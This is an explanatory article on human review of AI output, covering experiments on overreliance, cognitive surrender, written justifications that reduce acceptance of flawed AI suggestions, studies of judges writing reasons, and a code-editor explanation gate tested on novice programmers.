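# Human review of AI output: written restatement, separate checkers and red-teaming

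## Why do people accept wrong AI answers they were told to check?

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. A doctor considers a suggested diagnosis, a programmer reads generated code before adding it to a product, or a manager goes through a memo that a chatbot drafted. Organisations ask for this step because AI systems make mistakes, and because the false statements of a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) are as fluent as its true ones. Reviewers often miss these falsehoods. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had invented.

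### Four ways a review can end

Researchers describe what the reviewer does with the word *reliance*. The AI is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects its output, which gives four outcomes:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means judging each output separately, accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. Somebody who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will usually be right without having exercised any judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026) class this as mere compliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

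These words all refer to behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and Ibrahim and colleagues keep it separate because a person may doubt a system and still use its answer to save time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. It is one possible cause of overreliance, but fatigue or a tight deadline could also cause it on their own.

The table is also simpler than most LLM output. A reviewer who approves a memo with a sound recommendation and one wrong figure has relied appropriately on the recommendation but overrelied on the figure. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using questions with a single correct answer.

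### How often wrong answers get through

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured overreliance with seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has an obvious but wrong answer, and finding the correct one takes some thought. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people would first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some questions and the obvious wrong one on others, at random, with a short rationale in both cases.

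The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, which was worse than working alone. They were also more confident, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% for the people working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were false. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning.

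Accounts of the work give two figures for how often people accepted the wrong answers, 73% and 80%, and both come from the paper. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw presumably rounded that up to "over 80%" in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, and The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* also gives 80%. The other figure, 73.2%, is the same measure pooled over 1,372 people in all three experiments and a small online replication. It is lower at least partly because the pool includes people who earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had got it right. In the rest of the pooled cases, people overrode the assistant and answered either correctly (19.7%) or incorrectly (7.1%).

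Neither figure is the share of all wrong answers that people accepted. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions where it would have misled them, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions. Agreement also doesn't prove influence, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis discuss this as a general weakness of counting acceptances, and 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed record the person's own answer first, which lets researchers see whether the advice changed it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a safer measure of the harm here than the 80% figure.

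In the second experiment (485 people), some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among people who opened the chat, the time limit hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice, which was 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it. But in the pooled analysis, the share of people who overrode a wrong assistant and found the right answer fell by about 12 points under time pressure, to 6.2%.

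In the third experiment (450 people, online), a little over half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and saw at once whether they had been right. This group overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, although the accuracy figures are less encouraging.

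| Share of questions answered correctly | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Bonus and feedback raised every number in the bottom row. But these motivated people still did about 19 points worse with a wrong assistant than working alone, and the unmotivated group did about 12 points worse. In the third experiment, the no-assistant figure comes from one question per person, so the comparison is rough. Because bonus and feedback were always given together, we can't tell which of them caused the improvement.

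These participants were solving puzzles with optional help, a looser arrangement than a formal review. Shaw and Nave also don't think that deferring to the AI is always a mistake. It "may be entirely rational" on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people, according to *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Wharton Executive Education's account of the research for managers.

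### The disappearing "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right can say so and pass the question on, an option the four-cell table leaves out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having AI available affects people's use of that option. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always allowed people to decline. They chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. They used wrong advice because following good advice is sensible, so an experiment with good advice couldn't show whether people were deferring to the AI or using good sense.

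In one of the experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could consult it. Where no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that recorded confidence, the average was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

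Financial stakes helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder on every question, those with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2% and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also asked the AI for advice less often. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. In the last experiment, which had no stakes, the advice appeared on screen automatically, as it now does in many search engines, and the rate of declining fell just as steeply, from 35% without AI to 1% with it. Nobody has yet run the experiment with a model that is usually right. People may be just as reluctant to say "I don't know" when using such a model, but it would matter much less.

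People can learn which AI assistants to distrust if they find out when the answers are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this over five conversations in a row. Each participant answered a set of reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer, the wrong one, or a mixture. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, a gap that Jones and colleagues do not treat as a real difference. Trust tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. An office reviewer who approves a memo may not find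 out for months, if ever, whether it was wrong, so their situation is much closer to that of the no-feedback group.

### When checking is worth the trouble

An explanation from before most of these experiments fits them fairly well. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice about effort and not an unavoidable quirk of the mind. People weigh what checking costs them against what it gains them, not necessarily consciously, and skip it when it doesn't pay. They put the account in words, but a rough version in symbols is that a reviewer checks when

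*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the answer is wrong, *L* is what a missed error would cost the reviewer, and *c* is the effort of checking. Take a reviewer who thinks that 1 memo in 20 is wrong and that a missed error would cost her an hour of rework. Checking a memo is worth three minutes to her. If a proper check takes twenty, she will be inclined to skip it whatever her instructions, and the fact that the error might cost her employer a great deal more than an hour doesn't enter into it.

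Most of the earlier results fit this inequality. Bonuses raise *L*. A fluent, confident answer lowers *p*, and without feedback nothing raises it again. The time-pressure result fits poorly, because a time limit should raise *c*, yet Shaw and Nave's did not make people follow wrong advice noticeably more often. The inequality also assumes that people weigh up whether to check, whereas Shaw and Nave suspect that people may not know when they have deferred. Somebody who never notices the decision to skip a check can't weigh it up. The confidence results somewhat support Shaw and Nave's explanation. The effects of money somewhat support that of Vasconcelos and colleagues, although the sums were tiny and nobody knows how much of the gap larger stakes would close.

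Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by giving mazes to 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit from four options, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. This is closer to a review than the puzzle experiments, because participants had already seen the AI make mistakes during their own training and the researchers stressed that they could reject its suggestions. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route as an explanation, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

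Highlighting the route on the maze reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (a 50 × 50 grid) but made no measurable difference in the easy and medium ones. The account predicts this for the easy mazes, where solving the puzzle takes no more effort than following the highlight. Overreliance was no lower with written directions ("left, up, right, up") than with no explanation at any level of difficulty, because tracing the directions was about as much work as solving the maze. Overreliance fell to zero when the highlight changed colour once the route had crossed a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

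So an explanation helps when checking it is easier than doing the task. Many of the explanations that researchers had tried before did not meet that condition. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes a reading-comprehension experiment in which people could check the AI by reading the passage or by working through its explanation. Both took equal effort, and people tended to accept the answer instead. Raees and Papangelis list two common types of explanation, similar examples and the features that drove the answer, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. LLM explanations can also do harm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports Kim and colleagues' finding that such explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources, and visible inconsistencies in the explanation,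 reduced reliance on the incorrect ones.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that AI explanations improved people's accuracy on verbal logic questions but not on visual pattern puzzles. On the puzzles, 27 people went from 37.0% correct alone to 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, a separate group who saw an LLM's explanation got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, against 27.5%. One plausible reason for the difference between tasks is that readers can test a verbal argument line by line, but must match a verbal account of a picture to the picture before they can test it. The logic result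 is tentative because each group had only 20 people, and even those who saw explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

In one respect, the mazes make explanations look more useful than they would be with an LLM. Every time the simulated AI was wrong, it showed a route through a wall, which is an unmistakable sign of error. An LLM's rationale for a wrong recommendation usually contains no sign that obvious.

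### Counting both kinds of mistake

If explanations can't be counted on to make checking easy, an organisation can make checking compulsory. A *forcing step*, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is an action that a person must complete before accepting AI output, such as writing down a reason or waiting out a delay. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing steps reduced acceptance of both wrong and right predictions. The reduced acceptance of right predictions is easy to overlook, and a made-up example shows why it matters.

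A reviewer sees 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. She accepts 70 of the wrong ones and rejects 45 of the 900 right ones, for a total of 115 mistakes. Her employer then adds a forcing step. She now accepts only 40 of the wrong ones, but she is warier in general and rejects 90 of the right ones, for a total of 130 mistakes.

| | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Total mistakes |
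|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, everything accepted | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Reviewer with forcing step | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Overreliance has dropped from 70% to 40% of the wrong recommendations, but total mistakes have gone up. The employer would get the fewest mistakes by dismissing the reviewer and accepting every recommendation.

Comparing the total number of mistakes is a fair test of the forcing step only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. The step prevents 30 wrong acceptances and causes 45 wrong rejections, so, leaving aside the reviewer's time, it saves money when a wrong acceptance costs more than one and a half times as much as a wrong rejection. Suppose accepting a bad recommendation loses $1,000 and rejecting a good one loses $200. Mistakes then cost $79,000 without the step and $58,000 with it. If each kind of mistake loses $200, the totals are $23,000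 without the step and $26,000 with it. An experiment that reports only the fall in overreliance omits the change in wrong rejections, which an employer needs for this calculation. The employer also needs to know what each kind of mistake costs and how often its own reviewers make it.

### One memo, three designs

An analyst at an office choosing a supplier (the *prompter*) might ask a chatbot to compare the bids and draft a memo with a recommendation. A *checker* decides whether the memo is fit to use, and the head of purchasing, the decision-maker, signs the contract. In many offices, the analyst checks the memo herself by reading it quickly before she forwards it.

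An office can make the check more than a formality in three ways. It can require the analyst to restate the memo's argument in writing, or write down her reasons for accepting it, before she forwards it. It can give the checking to a colleague who did not prompt the model. Or it can red-team the recommendation by assigning a person or a model to find the strongest case against the recommended supplier before the head of purchasing signs. With any of these, the office can also require the checker to read the bids and pick a supplier before opening the memo.

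## Does having to write reasons make people reject bad AI suggestions?

An office that tells its analyst to "put the memo in your own words and say why you agree with it" is asking for both a *restatement*, which says in one's own words what the AI output says, and a *written justification*, which gives a reason for accepting or rejecting a particular piece of that output. Suppose the chatbot's memo recommends Supplier B as the cheapest but leaves out B's delivery charge. The analyst could write "The memo recommends B because B is cheapest", which is an accurate restatement but repeats the error. To justify the recommendation, she has to write down why she believes B is cheapest. An honest attempt would have her check the bids again, but she could also just write "B has the lowest price", which takes a few seconds and adds nothing to the restatement.

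### What read-back catches

Pilots and nurses routinely repeat instructions back to the person who gave them, a procedure known as read-back. When an air traffic controller clears a flight to climb to 8,000 feet, the pilot repeats the number and the controller listens for any difference. A nurse who takes a drug order by telephone writes it down and reads it back to the doctor. Read-back catches instructions that were misheard, but it is much less effective at catching instructions that were wrong when given. If the doctor says 50 milligrams but should have said 5, the nurse correctly reads back 50, and the doctor may well confirm it. Hearing the number again gives the doctor another chance to notice the slip, but no step in the procedure compares the dose with what the patient needs.

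A restated memo has the same weakness. Writing a summary may help the analyst notice that she misread a condition in the recommendation. But if the memo left out a delivery charge, a faithful summary leaves it out too, so the head of purchasing can't tell from the summary that it's missing.

### Why writing might help anyway

Putting an argument into words might also help because of the *self-explanation effect*. Psychologists have found that learners who explain material to themselves as they study tend to understand it better. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research in which prompting people to do this helped them monitor their understanding, find gaps in it and connect new information with what they already knew. An analyst who knows that suppliers usually charge for delivery might notice, while writing that B is cheapest, that the memo gives no delivery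 cost, but someone new to purchasing probably wouldn't.

Another is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it in 2002, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after writing. The illusion was much weaker for plain facts. Writing might therefore make an analyst less confident in a memo's argument about why B's maintenance plan will prevent breakdowns, but do little to her confidence in a wrong price. Explanation gates, which block AI output from use until the person has explained how it works, are based on the same idea.

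Both effects could come from restatement as well as justification, if the restatement explains why the conclusion follows. They could also come from writing that nobody else reads.

### Having to answer for the result

People who expect to defend a decision to somebody else have a reason to check it first. In the inequality from the previous section, this accountability raises *L*, the reviewer's loss from a missed error.

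In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Their participants performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors caused by deferring to the aid. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

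Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios and told some of them that they would be accountable. The instruction had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said afterwards that they *felt* accountable did behave differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that both pilots and students who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The instruction may have added little because airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. Accountability would probably help an office more where nobody currently answers for the AI's mistakes.

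### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

Tao and colleagues tested written justification in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their position in a debate about teaching. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the draft. The researchers had designed half to be sound and half to be flawed, with one of each kind on every topic.

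| Topic | What was wrong with the flawed suggestion |
|---|---|
| Theory | It offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | It recommended a data source irrelevant to the proposal |
| Analysis | It drew a logically wrong conclusion from possible results |
| Structure | It put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a proposal |

One of the researchers read a sample of 152 suggestions to check whether the model had followed the design, and found that 147 fitted it. The five that did not were all meant to be sound.

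An on-screen note warned students that AI content can include mistakes. The students were then randomly assigned to groups with different tasks. In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. In another, 64 students did the same and also wrote a brief reason for each decision.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
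| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Acceptance fell for all four kinds of flawed suggestion. Counting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, students who had to give reasons got about 2.2 of the eight decisions wrong on average, compared with about 3.4 for students who didn't. This is better than the hypothetical forcing step in the previous section, which prevented wrong acceptances by causing wrong rejections.

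General wariness would have lowered acceptance of sound suggestions too. To test whether the requirement affected the two kinds differently, Tao and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the *odds* of acceptance, meaning the chance of accepting a suggestion divided by the chance of rejecting it:

log odds = 1.927 + 0.399*R* − 1.064*F* − 1.713*RF*

*R* is 1 if the student had to write reasons and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if the suggestion was flawed and 0 if it was sound. The model also accounts for differences in how readily students accept suggestions and in how attractive the suggestions are.

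For a sound suggestion, *F* is 0, so requiring reasons adds 0.399 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.49. That rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). For a flawed suggestion, requiring reasons adds 0.399 − 1.713 = −1.314, which multiplies the odds by 0.27. The −1.713 is the interaction, which would be near zero if the requirement had made students equally warier of sound and flawed suggestions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.40 to −1.03, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

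The result for accepting all eight suggestions is less certain. The fall from 31% to 16% has a *p*-value of 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A third group of 62 students used a setup meant to resemble ordinary chatbots, which often list their suggestions and offer to apply them all. These students could accept everything, reject everything or accept some. Because of a configuration error, those who chose "some" could not then select more than one suggestion, so Tao and colleagues kept only the data on the initial choice between all, none and some. In this group, 32% accepted everything, about the same as the 31% who accepted all eight suggestions in the group that had to click on each one. Separate clicks apparently did little to stop students from accepting everything. Because of the error, it is unknown whether they helped students tell good suggestions from bad.

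Tao and colleagues conclude that articulating a reason is what helps students reject bad suggestions. Their experiment doesn't establish this, as they acknowledge, because writing reasons also takes longer. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent on the eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. The extra three minutes might have helped even if students had written nothing. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, although a hint alone should have made students more suspicious of the sound ones too.

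### What the students wrote

The reasons were often poor. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most commonly gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without looking at the case. One student accepted the invented theory with the reason "extra evidence always nice", and another accepted the irrelevant data source because more data would make the results look credible. Students who accepted the bad advice about structure tended to justify it by repeating the benefits described in the AI's suggestion, such as better flow.

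Students gave better reasons for rejecting some flawed suggestions than others. Most who rejected the faulty analysis had spotted the error in its logic. Many who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure wrote only that the change was unnecessary, and some pasted "Not really necessary" under every flawed suggestion. These short answers could reflect careful judgement or a wish to finish the form.

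The invented theory is the flaw most like the fictitious court cases that have embarrassed lawyers, and few students recognised it as an invention. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. A few of them had tried to look up the theory or the journal, while others noticed a conflict with what they knew or said they would need to read more. The most common reason, given by 24 students, was that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. These students were right to reject the theory, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a real study that disagreed with them, and presumably to accept an invented one that agreed.

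Many of the reasons were shallow, partly because students had little accountability to a reader. Nobody graded the reasons and the responses were anonymous, so students had little to lose by writing "worth adding", though they did expect to discuss the exercise in class afterwards. The form also didn't tell them what to check, and some students didn't know enough to do better, since it is hard to doubt a learning theory without knowing any. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring written reasons mostly helps people who are already well prepared, but they couldn't test this because the data were anonymous.

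Such a large improvement is a little puzzling given reasons like these. Students may benefit before they write anything. A student might look for a reason to accept a suggestion, fail to find one, and reject it with a word like "unnecessary", which would be a poor record of the student's thinking. Or a minority of students may have thought hard and produced most of the improvement. The published averages are compatible with either explanation.

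### Judges who write before they decide

Lawyers have long believed that writing improves judgement. They say that an opinion "won't write" when a judge tries to explain a decision and finds that the argument doesn't hold up. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this belief on serving judges in China. The experiment shows whether writing reasons can protect experienced professionals from an influence they should resist, though it didn't involve AI.

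The numbers come from an earlier version in Liu's thesis. In the main case, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and knocked them down, and one died. The 145 judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence and, if not, what sentence to give. Some also read that the woman was a government official and the stolen money was a bribe. This should have made no difference, because another trial would deal with the bribe.

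One group of judges went straight to the decision. Another first wrote down reasons that might justify each of the two possible verdicts. A third had to wait a minute before deciding and wrote nothing.

| Average sentence, in years | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

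Writing seems to have removed most of the bribe's effect on sentences. But each cell of the table has fewer than 30 judges, and the difference between the first two gaps is only marginally significant. Waiting worked as well as writing, which supports the suspicion that Tao's students gained partly from spending more time. On average, judges who decided directly took 206 seconds, those who had to wait took 284, and those who wrote took 322.

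Liu also checked whether writing reasons made judges ignore things that should matter. In a theft case, some judges read that the defendant had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. Those judges gave sentences about a year longer under all three procedures. The writing requirement weakened the bad influence but left the good one more or less unchanged, as it did with the sound suggestions in the classroom.

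In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) reported much weaker results from Sweden. They asked 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges how far a witness's conviction for arms trafficking damaged his credibility in an assault case. Some judges first had to give reasons why it would and why it would not. Among professional judges, 24% of those who gave no reasons and 21% of those who did held the conviction against the witness. Among lay judges, the figures were 37% and about 38%. The researchers call the evidence of a benefit for professional judges weak, and they found no benefit for lay judges.

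The Swedish exercise may have had little to correct, since most judges gave the conviction no weight in the first place. Also, only 96 professional judges returned a usable questionnaire when it asked for reasons, compared with 143 when it didn't. Zenker and colleagues suggest that busier judges may have skipped the longer form. If so, the request for reasons changed which judges replied, and the two groups are not strictly comparable.

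Liu's judges wrote about both verdicts before deciding, while Tao's students in the classroom experiment gave a reason for whichever decision they made. A student could therefore accept a suggestion on sight and think of a reason afterwards. None of these studies compared the two formats on AI output, but a form that asks for the case on both sides first at least makes it harder to write only a defence of the AI.

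Liu's published article adds an experiment on judges who delegate the writing of reasons, as many do to their law clerks, in which delegation reinforced the bias. An analyst would be in a similar position if she asked the chatbot to write her reasons for accepting its memo. She would have a fluent justification on file without having done any of the thinking. This could plausibly happen, since about 46% of the students in Tao and colleagues' main comparison said they had used AI while drafting their proposals, mostly to improve the writing.

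### A reason on file is weak evidence of a check

Experiments on judges suggest that written reasons may not show an organisation why its staff accepted something. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. They varied a legal precedent and some legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, and did not mention the defendants' characteristics. Liu points out that these judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges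 may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise a biased decision.

Something similar may happen with AI. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had 34 people with programming experience decide whether to accept changes to software. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each change and gave a full explanation, some review comments or no explanation. Participants mostly cited the code's readability and correctness as reasons for their decisions. When the AI gave no explanation, none of them cited agreement with it as a reason, although they often followed its recommendation. They may have reached the same view independently, but we can't tell from their written reasons. The study also can't show whether writing reasons improved anyone's decisions, because participants had to give reasons in all three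 conditions.

### From one lesson to a working week

The classroom result is the most direct evidence here that writing reasons helps people reject bad AI output, but it comes from one session of one course. Half of the suggestions were flawed, which Tao and colleagues say is well above the normal rate for current models. Only the difference between the groups is informative, and they warn against treating 65% or 41% as an estimate of how often people accept bad suggestions in practice.

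The extra time needed to prevent each bad acceptance also depends on how many suggestions are flawed. Students who considered the suggestions selectively spent about 22 seconds longer on each one when they had to write reasons, and the requirement prevented about 24 wrong acceptances for every 100 flawed suggestions shown. With half of the suggestions flawed, that is about three minutes for each bad acceptance prevented. If only 1 in 20 were flawed, and the requirement worked just as well, it would be about half an hour. Spending half an hour to prevent one bad acceptance is easily justified for a supplier contract but absurd for routine edits to an email.

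When errors are rare, the effect on sound suggestions also matters more. Acceptance of these rose in the experiment, which had 129 students, but the confidence interval includes a fall of about four percentage points. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions were flawed, requiring reasons would prevent about 12 wrong acceptances, but a four-point fall in acceptance of the other 950 would add 38 wrong rejections.

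The effect could be stronger or weaker at work. Tao and colleagues suggest that grading the exercise might have strengthened it, and a manager who reads the reasons might do the same in an office. But the students had no deadline like those at work, and Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure were less likely to replace an assistant's wrong answer with the right one. Liu mentions earlier research in which having to explain a choice made people worse at aesthetic judgements, so requiring reasons may work better for comparing bids than for choosing between AI-drafted logos.

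Writing reasons can also become a habit that takes little thought. Some students were already copying the same phrase from one box to the next within their first eight decisions. An analyst who has approved 300 sound memos will have a stock of acceptable sentences and will only need to paste one. Universities are adopting written justifications without knowing whether students start reusing them in this way. Tao and colleagues cite instructors in Australia who require students to keep a log with a 50-to-75-word justification for each AI output they use or reject. They found only one earlier study of such justifications in writing education, by Alshehri and colleagues. It combined the logs with a wider course of instruction, so it can't show what the justifications contributed.

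Tao and colleagues recommend telling people what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. In the supplier example, the analyst can answer "Why do you accept this recommendation?" with "B has the lowest price", but she would find it hard to answer "Which page of B's bid gives the total cost including delivery?" without opening the bid. The form should ask for as much when she accepts the memo as when she rejects it, because requiring reasons only for overriding the AI makes agreeing easier.

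There is less evidence for restatement than for justification, because none of these experiments had a group who only summarised the AI's output. They therefore don't support the common advice to put an answer in your own words before using it. To separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending time, Tao and colleagues propose adding a group who write something of similar length that involves no evaluation. Having that group summarise each suggestion would also test the advice. If those students rejected as many flawed suggestions as the students who gave reasons, the advice would have some support. If they rejected no more than students who only clicked, offices would know to ask for reasons instead of summaries.

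## Does explaining AI work in your own words help you correct it later?

Catching an error in AI output and understanding the output well enough to fix it later are different abilities. A programmer may be right to approve AI-written code because it works, yet not know how to fix it when it stops working. The purchasing analyst may forward a sound memo with a spreadsheet the chatbot built, then find that she can't correct the totals when Supplier B changes its delivery charge. Even a perfect check of the memo wouldn't have helped her, because the memo had no errors when she sent it.

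Most research on this question is about programming, where experimenters can break a program on purpose and see who can repair it. In the only experiment that tested required explanations this way, beginners who had to explain AI-written code were much better at repairing it than beginners who could use the code freely. It is less clear that explaining the code caused the difference.

### The explanation gate, step by step

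Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested an explanation gate built as an add-on for Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. "Epistemic debt" is the gap between how complex a program is and how much of it the programmer understands. The gate works like this:

1. The programmer asks the assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for some code. The add-on treats any sudden insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters as AI-written and blocks it.
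2. A window tells the programmer to explain the code's causal logic, including how it handles "state updates" (changes to the information the program keeps track of, such as which courses a student has chosen).
3. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, grades the explanation from 1 to 5.
4. A score of 3 or more releases the code. After a lower score the code stays blocked, and the programmer gets two or three guiding questions and tries again.

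The grades follow the SOLO taxonomy, an educational scale that ranks answers by how well they connect ideas. The examples below paraphrase the ones Sankaranarayanan gives for code that enrols a student in a course.

| Score | What the explanation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code, goes in a circle or misses the point | Clicking the button adds the course to the list |
| 2 | Picks out a relevant part without connecting it to the rest | A function sends the course ID to the database, then the screen changes |
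| 3 | Explains how the parts produce the result | The program waits for the database to confirm before updating the list, so the two can't disagree |
| 4 | Starts to cover unusual cases | Error handling prevents out-of-date information from appearing if the server fails, but timeouts may be a problem |
| 5 | Covers unusual cases and the wider design | The list updates at once, and the program undoes the change if the server request fails |

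A programmer who only restates the code scores 1, however well they word it. The gate therefore tests whether programmers can explain why code works, and its results don't support the looser advice to put AI output in your own words.

### Repairing the program without AI

The 78 participants were undergraduates and recent graduates of coding bootcamps in the United States. They knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 to work without AI, 26 to use it freely and 26 to use it with the gate. Everyone had 90 minutes to build an application that lets students choose courses.

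Then everyone lost access to AI, and the experimenter inserted a fault into each program. The working code showed a course only after the server confirmed the enrolment. The faulty code showed it immediately and did not remove it if the enrolment failed, so the course vanished when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

| | No AI | AI, no gate | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
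| Average score of the finished program | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups built programs of about the same quality, and the three-point difference could easily be chance. But 77% of the people with unrestricted AI failed to repair the fault, compared with 39% of the gated group. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates, calculated from the counts, runs from 14 to 63 percentage points.

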